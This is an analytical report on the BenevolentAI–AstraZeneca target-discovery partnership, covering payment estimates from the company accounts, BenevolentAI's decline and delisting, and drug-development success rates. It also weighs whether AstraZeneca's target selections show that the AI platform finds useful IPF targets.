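BenevolentAI received an upfront payment for the January 2022 extension that same month. The amount was undisclosed at the time, as Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca doubles down on BenevolentAI drug hunting partnership* noted, but BenevolentAI later reported it in its accounts as $15 million, or £11.8 million. Under accounting rules, the company could count the payment as revenue only as it did the work the payment covered. It recorded the remainder as deferred income, which is a liability because the company still owes the work.

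BenevolentAI measures its progress in staff days. If it expects a project to take 1,000 days and has completed 750, it counts three-quarters of the payment as revenue. By the end of 2022, it had counted about £8.9 million of the £11.8 million and deferred the other £2.9 million.

That is surprisingly fast for a three-year agreement, but AstraZeneca also provided money beyond the upfront payment. BenevolentAI reported revenue of £5.3 million for the first half of 2023, when AstraZeneca selected no targets and BenevolentAI had not yet signed its next big partner. The deferred £2.9 million could account for only part of this, so at least £2.4 million must have been new money from AstraZeneca, probably research funding.

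BenevolentAI normally counts a milestone payment as revenue in full as soon as it meets the condition. If the payment has to be spent on further work on the same programme, the company defers it in the same way as an upfront payment.

The upfront payment for the 2019 agreement has not been published, but it was probably no more than £6.1 million. That is the sum of two figures in BenevolentAI's accounts: about £3.5 million of revenue from AstraZeneca that year and £2.6 million of deferred income at the end of it. If some of that total was research funding, the upfront payment was smaller.

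### Estimating the payment

BenevolentAI's revenue for 2022 was £10.6 million, all of it from AstraZeneca. It included three milestone payments, two for IPF and one for kidney disease. Most of the revenue came from the upfront payment, so the milestone payments averaged far less than a third of the total, or about £3.5 million.

A better method is to work out how much new income BenevolentAI earned or billed during the year:

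new income = revenue + deferred income at the end of the year − deferred income at the start

Deferred income rose by £2.84 million in 2022, from £0.03 million to £2.87 million. Adding this to the £10.56 million counted as revenue gives £13.4 million of new income. Subtracting the upfront payment of £11.8 million leaves £1.6 million for the three milestones and everything else, so the milestones averaged at most £0.53 million each. This result doesn't depend on how quickly BenevolentAI counted the upfront payment as revenue, because deferred income includes any part not yet counted.

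The same calculation works for the other two periods in which AstraZeneca selected targets.

| Period | Revenue | Change in deferred income | Upfront payment | Remainder | Selections | Maximum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £4.6m | −£2.7m | None | £1.9m | 2 | £0.97m |
| 2022 | £10.6m | +£2.8m | £11.8m | £1.6m | 3 | £0.53m |
| First half of 2024 | £2.8m | −£1.4m | None | £1.4m | 2 | £0.72m |

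These are upper limits, and the actual payments were probably smaller. The £1.6 million for 2022 also covers any research funding AstraZeneca paid that year, including for the one-year extension of the first agreement. The 2024 figure includes any new income from a second partner, the German drug company Merck KGaA.

The biggest uncertainty is the exchange rate. The pound was worth about $1.35 in January 2022. At that rate, $15 million would be about £11.1 million instead of £11.8 million. BenevolentAI did not explain the difference. If it recorded the payment at the lower figure, the remainder would rise to £2.3 million and the limit to nearly £0.8 million per milestone.

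The limits are also averages, so AstraZeneca could in theory have paid almost the whole remainder for the third IPF target and next to nothing for the other two. That is unlikely, because contracts tend to set the same payment for the same event.

The partnership's total income is consistent with these limits. In September 2024, BenevolentAI reported a total of about £32 million since 2019. It had already recorded about £30.8 million in revenue from AstraZeneca by mid-2023. That leaves little more than £1 million for the following year, when AstraZeneca selected its heart failure and lupus targets.

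Together, the seven selections earned BenevolentAI no more than £5 million or £6 million, less than a fifth of the £32 million. AstraZeneca spent most of the money on the search for targets.

### What AstraZeneca paid per target

The total cost of the search is a better measure of a target's price than the milestone is. Under the first agreement, AstraZeneca paid about £16.5 million and selected five targets, or roughly £3.3 million per target. The second agreement seems to have cost about £15.5 million for two targets, more than twice as much per target.

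Seven targets are too few to show that the method had become less productive. AstraZeneca may have found heart failure and lupus harder, or have been more selective about which targets it accepted. These figures also leave out AstraZeneca's spending on its own scientists and laboratories, which did the experimental testing and may well have cost more than BenevolentAI's fees.

The $15 million upfront payment was only about 0.03% of AstraZeneca's 2022 revenue. The company could afford to try the platform without being convinced that it worked, and to drop a selected target without losing much.

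The accounts also show roughly when BenevolentAI did its share of the work. Its revenue from AstraZeneca rose from £3.5 million in 2019 to £6.8 million in 2020, then fell to £4.6 million in 2021, even though AstraZeneca made its first selections that year. A government grant linked to staff time on the partnership fell from £179,000 in 2020 to £90,000 in 2021, which Odyssey Acquisition attributed to staff spending less time on the partnership.

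BenevolentAI's work on the first agreement therefore seems to have peaked in 2020, before AstraZeneca had selected any target for IPF. This fits the idea that the platform produced candidates fairly early and AstraZeneca spent much of the next two years testing them. The timing doesn't prove this, because the partners may have returned to the platform for new candidates, and the grant covered both diseases.

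### The partnership and BenevolentAI's losses

AstraZeneca was BenevolentAI's main source of revenue from 2019 until the Merck agreement of 2023, but BenevolentAI spent far more than it earned. The table gives its operating loss, which is its running costs minus its revenue. The last column leaves out items that BenevolentAI classed as exceptional, such as the costs of listing its shares and cutting jobs.

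| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss without exceptional items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £4.6m | £59.2m | Not given |
| 2020 | £6.9m | £65.4m | Not given |
| 2021 | £4.6m | £121.3m | £107.7m |
| 2022 | £10.6m | £197.0m | £94.6m |
| First half of 2023 | £5.3m | £45.9m | £40.6m |
| First half of 2024 | £2.8m | £32.3m | £30.0m |

The losses in the table add up to £521 million, excluding the second half of 2023. Over £83 million of the 2022 loss was a non-cash accounting charge for the stock market listing. With exceptional items removed where BenevolentAI gave the figures, the total is close to £400 million, more than 12 times what the AstraZeneca partnership had brought in.

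The partnership itself was probably not losing money. In the first half of 2023, the direct costs of BenevolentAI's work for partners came to £0.8 million, against revenue of £5.3 million. Most of the company's spending went on its own drugs and the platform.

But the direct costs do not include building the platform, which BenevolentAI needed in order to have anything to sell. In 2022, the company spent £21.9 million on technology, £43.2 million on drug discovery and £16.5 million on running the business, excluding shares and options for staff. It had one contract as large as AstraZeneca's was that year and would have needed almost eight to cover this spending. Research tax credits from the British government brought in £12.1 million in 2022, more than the revenue from AstraZeneca.

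BenevolentAI stayed in business only because investors expected one of its drugs, or a partner's drug, to eventually earn a great deal. AstraZeneca was one of them. BenevolentAI's chief executive, Joanna Shields, wrote that the 2022 extension had led AstraZeneca to make "a significant cash investment" in the company as part of its stock market listing that April.

So when AstraZeneca selected the third IPF target six months later, it probably owned shares in the company that had helped find it. That gave AstraZeneca a small financial interest in good news about BenevolentAI, which is a reason to discount its executives' compliments in the announcements. But the shareholding is a poor explanation for the selection itself, because a drug project costs many times more than the milestone payment, and starting one on a bad target to support a small shareholding would make no sense.

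### The Merck agreement

In September 2023, BenevolentAI (2023) announced an agreement with Merck worth "up to $594 million", plus royalties. Unlike in the AstraZeneca partnership, BenevolentAI was to find compounds against three initial targets, in cancer, neurology and immunology, and develop them until Merck could prepare them for trials.

The $594 million was the total payable if the projects reached every discovery, development and sales milestone, which very few projects do. The only sum due on signing was "a low double-digit million dollar" payment, probably between 2% and 4% of that total.

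Chemistry also cost more to provide than target identification. In the first half of 2024, the direct costs of the two partnerships rose to £3.6 million, more than the £2.8 million they brought in. BenevolentAI expected the Merck agreement to be profitable overall, because later milestones would let it count revenue for work already done. Until it reached those milestones, replacing AstraZeneca's business with Merck's made its accounts look worse.

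### Job cuts, a new strategy and delisting

BenevolentAI's decline began in the spring of 2023, when its most advanced drug, the eczema treatment BEN-2293, failed in a trial. The company announced a restructuring that May and a second in April 2024. The second cut its workforce by about 30% and closed its American business. BenevolentAI had employed an average of 354 people in 2022 and expected to have around 180 by the end of 2024.

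The AstraZeneca work was winding down at the same time, and BenevolentAI's revenue in the first half of 2024 was 46% lower than a year earlier. The two target selections in May and June did little to offset the decline.

BenevolentAI was also running out of cash. It had £130.2 million at the end of 2022, £72.9 million a year later and £38.1 million in June 2024. It had used almost £35 million in the first half of 2024, and at that rate the rest would have lasted little more than six months. With lower costs and a £12.1 million tax credit received in July, the company expected its cash to last until late in the third quarter of 2025.

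Investors had lost confidence in BenevolentAI long before. They paid €10 a share when it listed in April 2022. The price had fallen to €3.50 at the end of that year, less than three months after the third IPF target was announced, and to €0.49 in June 2024.

BenevolentAI's management also changed. Joerg Moeller, who had made his career at large drug companies, became chief executive in January 2024. Kenneth Mulvany, the founder, had left the board in 2022 and returned in May 2024. By December he was executive chairman and was calling himself an "activist shareholder", an investor who pushes for changes in how a company is run.

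On 11 December 2024, BenevolentAI announced what it called a "major strategic overhaul". It would concentrate on technology and turn parts of the platform into separate products that drug companies could use in their own research. It also planned to find partners for its early drug projects sooner, so that it would pay for less of their development. The company would cut more jobs and consider leaving the stock exchange to save money. It expected these measures to make its cash last into 2027.

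With the new plan, BenevolentAI came close to admitting that its old business model had failed. In 2022 it had told investors that it intended to sell its own drugs around the world, with a first launch in the second half of the decade. Two and a half years later, it was going back to selling technology to other drug companies. The AstraZeneca partnership was its best evidence that they would buy it, and Peter Allen, the deputy chair, cited the seven milestones in the announcement.

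On 12 March 2025, shareholders approved delisting BenevolentAI from the Amsterdam exchange, with over 95% of votes in favour. According to BenevolentAI, the listed company merged into Osaka Holdings that day and ceased to exist. Osaka Holdings then took the name BenevolentAI, and the shares left the exchange the next day.

### Who would receive future payments

If AstraZeneca ever sells a drug that acts on the third IPF target, it will owe royalties to whoever then holds BenevolentAI's rights under the contract. In a merger of this kind, the surviving company normally takes over the other's contracts and subsidiaries, so the rights to milestone payments and royalties probably stayed within the renamed BenevolentAI group in March 2025.

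It's less clear who holds the rights to future royalties in late 2026. Companies that need money sometimes sell such rights to specialist investors, and a private company can often do so without announcing it. Before its delisting, BenevolentAI forecast that its cash would last into 2027, but the forecast depended on cuts it had not yet made.

The rights would be hard to value in any case, because only AstraZeneca knows which of the seven targets it is still working on. A buyer would have to estimate the chance for each one.

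### Looking for the targets in AstraZeneca's pipeline

No published source connects a drug in AstraZeneca's pipeline with any of the three IPF targets. AstraZeneca may still be working on them. Drug companies' published pipelines generally start with drugs already in human trials, and a project that began in October 2022 could easily still be in the laboratory four years later.

A new IPF drug from AstraZeneca could have come from outside its partnership with BenevolentAI. The company has an experimental IPF treatment, AZD8965, but nothing published links it to BenevolentAI. AstraZeneca also ran its own CRISPR screens for IPF targets during the partnership, and it works with other AI companies. In 2026 it made an agreement with insitro, an American company that uses machine learning to discover drugs.

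The best public evidence of whether any target had advanced is the number of milestones, which was still seven in December 2024, one for each selected target. A target that had passed the next paid stage should have added an eighth, so apparently none had, although the first kidney disease target had been in the portfolio for almost four years, the first IPF target for three and the third for just over two.

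How discouraging this is depends on which stage triggered the next payment. If AstraZeneca owed money on choosing a candidate drug, four years without a payment would suggest the kidney disease project was slow or had stopped. If the next payment was due only at the start of a human trial, the delay would be normal. For the third IPF target, two years was too short to mean much in either case.

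## The odds that a selected target becomes a medicine

By historical rates, a newly selected target has about a 4% chance of leading to an approved drug, and three targets have about a 12% chance of producing at least one. Paul and colleagues published these rates in 2010, using data from 13 large drug companies and Eli Lilly's records, so the rates come from a time when the industry made little use of AI to choose targets.

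### From target to approval

Chemists begin by looking for hits, compounds that act on the target. They can test a large collection of compounds, start from small fragments of molecules, or use software to predict which compounds will fit the target, according to *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*. They develop the best hits into leads and refine a lead into a candidate drug. Researchers then test the candidate in animals to find out which doses cause harm and what dose is safe to try first in people.

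Phase I trials usually involve healthy volunteers and measure safety and how the body handles the drug. In phase II, patients take the drug, often for the first time, and researchers learn whether altering the target's activity helps patients. Phase III tests the drug in a much larger group, for about a year in most IPF trials. Regulators then decide whether to approve it.

*Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the success rates and durations that Paul and colleagues used for each stage. The last two columns below apply the rates to 100 targets and the durations to a target selected in October 2022.

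| Stage | Success rate | Months | Left out of 100 targets | End of stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hit | 80% | 12 | 80 | October 2023 |
| Turning a hit into a lead | 75% | 18 | 60 | April 2025 |
| Improving the lead | 85% | 24 | 51 | April 2027 |
| Animal safety and other preclinical work | 69% | 12 | 35 | April 2028 |
| Phase I | 54% | 18 | 19 | October 2029 |
| Phase II | 34% | 30 | 6.5 | April 2032 |
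| Phase III | 70% | 30 | 4.5 | October 2034 |
| Submission to launch | 91% | 18 | 4.1 | April 2036 |

The overall chance is the product of the eight rates:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.69 × 0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91 ≈ 0.041

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives the same total of 4.1%. At that rate, a company needs about 24 targets for each drug it launches.

The durations add up to 13.5 years. On this schedule, chemists would still be improving a lead against the third IPF target in December 2026, if the project had survived, and 40 out of 100 such projects would already have failed. The schedule may be optimistic for the later stages, because clinical development slowed in 2025, when the gaps between successive trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

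Phase II is the hardest stage, and about two-thirds of drugs fail there. Kimmitt and Vieira cite an analysis of phase II and III failures between 2013 and 2015, in which 52% of the drugs failed because they didn't work well enough and 24% because of safety. The rest failed for strategic, commercial or operational reasons. Drugs often prove ineffective because the target was wrong, but it can also happen because too little of the drug reaches the lung or the trial was too short. Better target selection should therefore help most in phase II. If it doubled the success rate there from 34% to 68%, the overall chance of success would also double, to 8.2%.

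### One target or three

If the chances of AstraZeneca's three IPF targets are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a medicine is 1 minus the chance that all three fail:

1 − (1 − 0.041)³ ≈ 0.12

The same sum for all seven targets from the partnership gives about 25%.

Researchers have published newer success rates for clinical trials, but estimates for the laboratory stages remain scarce. The table below therefore combines the newer trial rates with the older figures' 35% chance of reaching phase I. Kimmitt and Vieira summarise all of the trial rates, and the highest comes from Wong, Siah and Lo's *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019).

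| Source of the trial rates | Period covered | Phase I to approval | One target | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | Published in 2010 | 11.7% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Wong, Siah and Lo | 2000–2015 | 13.8% | 4.9% | 14% |
| Thomas and colleagues | 2006–2015 | 9.6% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Dowden and Munro | 2015–2017 | 7% | 2.5% | 7% |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers handle gaps in the data. When a drug was in phase III but the database had no record of its phase II trial, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed phase II. This is sensible but raises the estimated success rate. A 2020 analysis by Pammolli and colleagues implies that about 2% of drugs succeeded from phase I onwards in 2010–2013, far below other estimates.

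AstraZeneca may do better than average. Its reported success rate from candidate drug to the end of phase III is 19%. Combined with the older rates for the stages before and after, that would give one target an almost 9% chance of becoming a medicine, and three targets a 24% chance of producing at least one. These estimates assume that the company's improvement was real and has lasted.

IPF, however, lowers the estimate. In one study that Kimmitt and Vieira describe, about 9% of respiratory drugs that entered trials won approval, roughly half the average for all drugs. Another study found that many late failures involved drugs with new mechanisms for diseases that lacked good treatments, which is roughly the kind of drug the partners wanted to make.

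The three targets' chances of success probably aren't independent. The same platform helped to find them, and AstraZeneca may have tested them in the same kinds of cells and animals. If those tests poorly predict what works in people with IPF, all three could fail for the same reason. For example, each target might have a 20.6% chance of becoming a medicine if the partners' methods work well for IPF, and no chance if they don't. If there is a one in five chance that the methods work well, the average chance for one target is still 4.1%, but the chance of at least one success is 10%, down from 12% if the targets were independent.

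Even this strong dependence makes only a modest difference, because two successes would be unlikely anyway. But if two of the targets were so similar that they always succeeded or failed together, AstraZeneca would in effect have two chances instead of three, and the total would fall to 8%. If all three were that similar, it would be 4%.

### How much genetic evidence helps

Choosing targets with genetic evidence is the best-supported way to improve these odds. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that drug programmes with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as those without it.

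They started with a commercial database of drug development and collected 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a target and a disease that a company had tried to treat through it. They compared these with 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. A pair had genetic support if its target gene had a link to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3% of the pairs. The researchers then calculated the relative success:

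relative success = success rate with genetic support ÷ success rate without it

For example, if 26 of 100 supported programmes and 10 of 100 unsupported ones reached the market, the relative success would be 2.6.

The advantage was greatest in phases II and III, where a drug against the wrong target is most likely to fail. For respiratory diseases as a group, the relative success was above 3. For evidence from single-gene inherited diseases, it was 3.7, probably in part because scientists can be surer which gene is responsible. Neither the size of a variant's effect nor its frequency clearly made a difference. By this reasoning, the large effect of the MUC5B variant on the risk of IPF is less useful to a drug company than knowing that MUC5B is the gene involved.

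If about 7% of the drugs behind the older success rates had genetic support, a relative success of 2.6 implies that 27% of supported drugs and 10.5% of the others would get from phase I to approval. After allowing for the stages before phase I, a supported target would have a nearly 10% chance of becoming a medicine, compared with just under 4% for an unsupported one. It is unknown which figure is closer for the third IPF target.

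*Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019), an earlier analysis by scientists at the drug company AbbVie, also found that drugs whose targets had genetic evidence were more than twice as likely to be approved when the causal gene was clear. For diseases caused by a single gene, the evidence also predicted later successes.

This matters because most of the genetic evidence in the larger study appeared after companies had started their programmes. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes a similar criticism of earlier studies, which looked back at programmes that companies had mostly not chosen for genetic reasons. It is less clear how well a company would do if it picked targets from a list of genes linked to a disease.

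Judging by type 2 diabetes, such a list would contain few successful targets. By 2020, large studies of common variants had linked 217 genes to the disease. Excluding genes with stronger evidence from a single-gene form of diabetes, only one was the target of an approved diabetes drug. Of the 19 genes known to cause single-gene forms, 4 were targets of approved drugs. So genetic evidence can considerably improve the prospects of a drug in trials, even though most genes linked to a disease never yield a drug.

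Minikel and colleagues also couldn't account for whether a variant increased or reduced a gene's activity. Damaging variants in TERT greatly raise the risk of IPF, which suggests that a drug would need to restore the protein's function. That is often harder than blocking a protein, so strong genetic evidence can point to a target that is hard to make a drug for.

### Counts of AI-discovered drugs

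The best-known early count of AI-discovered drugs comes from Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today* (2024). By December 2023, 21 of the 24 such drugs that had completed phase I had succeeded, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. That is 88%, compared with 40–65% for other drugs, as Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) reported. Because the sample is only 24 drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The phase II success rate was about 40%, based on even fewer drugs, so there was no clear sign of an advantage over the historical rate.

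A more recent count shows a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small drug companies' programmes that had verified use of AI with those that did not. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase I, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in phase II, and too few AI drugs had completed phase III for a comparison. The AI group was small, and success rates across the industry had not improved.

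These counts are weak evidence about AI-chosen targets because "AI-discovered" covers several kinds of work. Researchers may use AI to choose the target, design a molecule against a known target, or find a new use for an existing drug. Jayatunga and colleagues counted all of these, along with vaccines and antibodies. In the newer group, the largest share of programmes had used AI to design the molecule, usually against a known target. A smaller share had used it to find the target, and only a handful for both.

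Combining the different kinds of AI-discovered drugs is practical because few have finished any trial, so separate counts would be too small to analyse. Companies also have an interest in describing a programme as AI-discovered, whatever the software did.

In phase I, a healthy volunteer can tolerate a well-designed molecule whether or not its target has anything to do with IPF. Good phase I results therefore suggest that AI helps chemists make safe molecules with good drug-like properties, or that companies using AI have been choosing safer projects. They provide almost no evidence about the choice of target. Phase II is the first test of that choice in patients, and the counts there show no advantage for AI so far.

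Raising the phase I success rate from 54% to 75% would increase the overall chance that a target becomes a medicine from 4.1% to 5.7%. Even that gain might not apply to the AstraZeneca partnership, because BenevolentAI supplied only the targets.

### How Insilico chose TNIK

Rentosertib is a better test of AI-based target selection in IPF than these counts. Insilico Medicine, a drug company that builds its own AI software, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and has tested the drug in patients. No other IPF drug with an AI-identified target has advanced as far. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the work up to the first trials in healthy people.

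The target is TNIK, a kinase that helps pass signals inside cells by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins, which switches them on or off. Insilico found it with PandaOmics, a commercial program that combines several ways of ranking genes. The team gave the program gene activity measurements and other molecular data from IPF patients' tissue. The program also used networks of interacting proteins, scientific papers, grant applications and clinical trial records, and it corrected for the tendency of well-connected genes to rank too highly.

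The scientists then limited the search to kinases and filtered for novelty and for whether a small molecule could bind to the protein. TNIK ranked first among the five top candidates. That is less impressive than ranking first among all of the roughly 19,000 human genes, but the restriction made sense because chemists have a lot of experience with kinases and nintedanib blocks several of them.

Researchers already knew TNIK as a possible cancer target and had linked it to several processes involved in scarring, including TGF-beta signalling. It was novel only in that nobody had tried to treat IPF by blocking it. In published data from individual lung cells, TNIK was more active in IPF patients' myofibroblasts, and in some of their immune and airway cells, than in the same cells from unaffected people.

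Insilico had tested PandaOmics with data split by date, but the test measured how well PandaOmics predicted which targets drug companies would take up, not which would help patients.

To design the molecule, the team used published structures of TNIK and another of its programs, Chemistry42. The software proposed compounds that would fit into the pocket where the enzyme holds ATP, the molecule that supplies its phosphate. Many kinases have similar pockets, so the team favoured compounds that also reached into a less common cavity behind the ATP pocket. The first good compounds bound strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Chemists improved them to produce INS018_055, later named rentosertib.

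The company took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a candidate for preclinical development. In the historical schedule above, getting from a selected target to a candidate takes 54 months. A faster project can still have the wrong target.

Rentosertib reduced signs of scarring in cells, mice and rats. In tests against a panel of kinases, it blocked TNIK most strongly, halving that kinase's activity at 31 nanomolar. At higher concentrations below 1,000 nanomolar, it also blocked several other kinases involved in scarring, including TGFBR1, part of the receptor through which TGF-beta acts.

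This makes it harder to judge the AI's choice of target. If rentosertib helps patients, some of the benefit could come from blocking TGF-beta's receptor, a target any fibrosis researcher could have suggested. When the team silenced the TNIK gene in a line of lung cancer cells, they saw changes that resembled the drug's effects, so blocking TNIK probably accounts for at least part of what the drug does. How large a part depends on the drug's concentration in patients' lungs and how strongly it blocks each kinase there.

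### Rentosertib in patients

After a trial in 78 healthy volunteers and a separate one in China, Insilico began a phase IIa trial, a small, early test in patients, in June 2023. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, and Insilico describes them in its own account, *AI Meets IPF*.

The trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned 18 to take 30 mg of rentosertib once a day, 18 to take 30 mg twice a day, 18 to take 60 mg once a day, and 17 to take a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. About half of the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone.

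The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in all four groups, serious ones were rare, and they went away when patients stopped taking the drug. The side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Liver problems could become a serious drawback because IPF patients may need treatment for years, and nintedanib and pirfenidone can also harm the liver. A 12-week trial with 54 people on the drug would probably miss an uncommon but dangerous reaction.

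The researchers also measured FVC.

| Group | Patients | Average change in FVC after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

An increase in FVC is encouraging because the older drugs only slow its loss. The gap between the two groups was 119 mL, but a rough calculation from their intervals gives a range of about −11 to +248 mL, so chance alone could explain it. The 60 mg group was also one of three that took rentosertib, and the effect in the best of several small groups usually looks larger than it is.

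A single patient could noticeably change the averages. One patient on placebo and one on the lowest dose each had FVC readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, so their true baselines are uncertain. In a group of 17, a 600 mL error for one person moves the average by 35 mL. Insilico also presented an analysis without these two patients.

Blood tests gave some support for the drug acting on scarring. Levels of a protein connected with collagen production fell in all the rentosertib groups, most clearly at 60 mg, and patients with larger falls tended to have better changes in FVC. However, the researchers measured many proteins in an exploratory analysis, so some such patterns would appear by chance.

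Insilico also planned a similar 12-week trial in the United States with 60 patients. A phase III trial of rentosertib began in 2026. If patients taking the drug lose less FVC over a year or more, that will be the first strong evidence that software can pick a useful new target for IPF. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the problem could be the molecule, the dose or the target.

### How other IPF drugs have done

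Drugs for IPF that look promising in a small trial often disappoint in a large one. The antibody pamrevlumab slowed the loss of FVC in a phase II trial with 103 patients, but in 2023 it did not convincingly do so in a phase III trial with 356. Years of laboratory evidence had supported its target, a protein called connective tissue growth factor. Rentosertib's phase IIa trial was smaller and shorter than pamrevlumab's phase II trial.

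Other drugs fail earlier. GSK stopped a phase II trial of GSK3915393, which enrolled 158 people with IPF, after a planned early look at the data showed no benefit, according to the registry entry for *A Study to Evaluate the Efficacy and Safety of GSK3915393*. GSK's trial register also lists the trial as halted early.

Boehringer Ingelheim had more success with nerandomilast, which American regulators approved in October 2025. It was the first new IPF drug in the United States since nintedanib and pirfenidone in 2014. In a phase III trial with 1,177 patients, those on the higher dose lost an average of about 115 mL of FVC over a year, compared with about 184 mL for those on placebo. Most patients in both groups were also taking one of the older drugs. The 69 mL difference was enough for approval, although the trial didn't show a clear reduction in the combined risk of sudden worsening, hospital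 admission for breathing problems, or death. This difference is also much smaller than the apparent 119 mL gain with rentosertib in only 12 weeks, which is another reason to suspect that the rentosertib figure is too high.

Nerandomilast, a new IPF drug, mainly blocks PDE4B, an enzyme from a family that other companies had already targeted in lung disease. A company that considers only novel targets therefore gives up some chances of finding a new IPF drug.

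The latest large result came on 12 October 2026, when Bristol Myers Squibb announced that admilparant had met its main goal in a phase III trial, but only at the lower of two doses. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled about 1,255 adults and divided them equally between 60 mg twice a day, 120 mg twice a day and a placebo. After 52 weeks, the 60 mg group had lost significantly less FVC than the placebo group. The 120 mg group also lost less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

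Admilparant blocks a receptor called LPA1, which helps draw fibroblasts to injured tissue. If blocking it slows scarring, a higher dose would normally work at least as well as a lower one, so the result raises some doubt about how large the benefit is. But more patients on the higher dose may have stopped taking it because of side effects, or the two doses may have worked almost equally well, with only one reaching statistical significance. The company's announcement didn't give the size of the effect at either dose, so outsiders couldn't yet tell which explanation was more likely.

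More drugs are in development. *Four Major Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Advances From 2026* (McCrear, 2026) highlights inhaled treprostinil, which doctors already use for high blood pressure in the lungs, and taladegib, which blocks the hedgehog signalling pathway. In an early trial of taladegib, scans suggested an increase in lung volume. AstraZeneca is also preparing to test AZD8965 in a phase IIb trial with 359 patients, according to the company's registry entry, *A Phase IIb Study to Evaluate the Efficacy, Safety, and Tolerability*.

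These drugs raise the standard that a medicine based on the third IPF target would have to meet. When AstraZeneca selected the target in 2022, doctors had two drugs for IPF. By the mid-2030s, when such a medicine might be ready, many patients could be taking two or three drugs that slow the disease. A trial would then have to show an additional benefit in people whose FVC was already falling more slowly, and a smaller benefit would take more patients to detect.

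## What the selection shows about the AI

When BenevolentAI announced the third IPF target, its chief executive, Joanna Shields, said that the new milestones provided "repeated validation" of the platform. In the company's 2022 results, five months later, Shields described the AstraZeneca partnership as "strong scientific and commercial validation". Neither statement sets out the reasoning, but it is presumably this:

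1. The targets came from the Benevolent Platform.
2. AstraZeneca, an expert buyer, tested them and paid for them.
3. Therefore the platform finds good targets.

AstraZeneca's selections are direct evidence that a drug company wants to work on these AI-identified targets. People with IPF care about whether drugs that act on the targets would help them, which only trials can establish.

### How much of the work the AI did

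The first premise is partly true. BenevolentAI said the partners discovered the targets "using" the platform, and that scientists from both companies used it to study how the diseases work and test ideas. Mene Pangalos of AstraZeneca likewise credited AI combined with "human expertise".

A claim about the AI depends on how many of the seven targets AstraZeneca would have missed without it. The company had its own knowledge graph and CRISPR screens. If its scientists would have found five of the seven anyway, the platform contributed only two, however highly it ranked the others. Nobody outside the partnership can estimate the real number, and AstraZeneca may not care who deserves the credit if the combined approach works.

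AstraZeneca's data also makes it harder to judge how much the AI contributed. If the decisive evidence for the third IPF target was in that data, a much simpler method might have found the same gene. BenevolentAI could have checked by rerunning its ranking without AstraZeneca's data and seeing how far the selected targets fell. This would have taken little computing time, but neither company has published such a comparison.

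Users can also limit what the software adds. Smith and colleagues, who worked at BenevolentAI, warned that users' conscious or unconscious biases can steer a search towards areas scientists already understand well. A team could therefore use the platform for months and still select genes its members already favoured.

### What AstraZeneca's decision adds

The second premise is stronger. AstraZeneca had good reason to be strict, because a drug project costs far more than a milestone payment. Its scientists could also see experimental results that outsiders can't.

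BenevolentAI announced only the targets that AstraZeneca selected. If AstraZeneca's tests wrongly passed one bad target in ten, 70 worthless proposals would produce seven selections on average. The platform was probably much better than that, but the announcements alone can't rule out a worthless platform because they don't give the number of rejected proposals.

The selection also had no comparison group. AstraZeneca gets targets from its own laboratories, universities and other companies, and it tests and pays for those too. The same three-step argument would "validate" all of these sources. To show that its platform is better than the others, BenevolentAI would need to know what share of each source's proposals AstraZeneca accepted and how the accepted ones turned out.

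The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the target will help patients because AstraZeneca chose it. AstraZeneca also chose to work on all of its candidate drugs from 2005–2010, and only 4% of them made it through phase III. The company has since tightened its criteria, but most of the projects that any drug company selects still fail.

### Seven targets, a longer contract and an investment

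BenevolentAI's defenders can reply that AstraZeneca selected seven targets across four diseases, extended the contract and bought shares in the company.

The seven selections make it unlikely that the first was a fluke. They also support BenevolentAI's claim that its method isn't limited to one disease. They are weaker as repeated validation because AstraZeneca made all seven decisions, probably using similar standards. If its laboratory models of IPF are misleading, the company could have been wrong about all three IPF targets.

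The extension is better evidence, because when AstraZeneca signed it in January 2022, it had seen the platform's failures as well as its successes and still agreed to pay for searches in two new diseases. It evidently thought the service was worth the price, but the price was small for a company of its size, and it may have wanted the platform as an addition to its own methods without thinking it superior. AstraZeneca had selected only two targets by then, and neither had led to a drug in trials. No further extension seems to have followed when the second agreement ended.

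The investment is the weakest evidence about target selection because anyone who bought shares was investing in BenevolentAI's own drugs and management as well as its software. It also grew out of the contract extension, so it was hardly a separate sign of confidence.

Together, the replies make a decent case that BenevolentAI provided a useful service to a demanding customer. The drugs that BenevolentAI has identified and others have tested are better evidence of whether its AI leads to treatments that work.

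### Baricitinib

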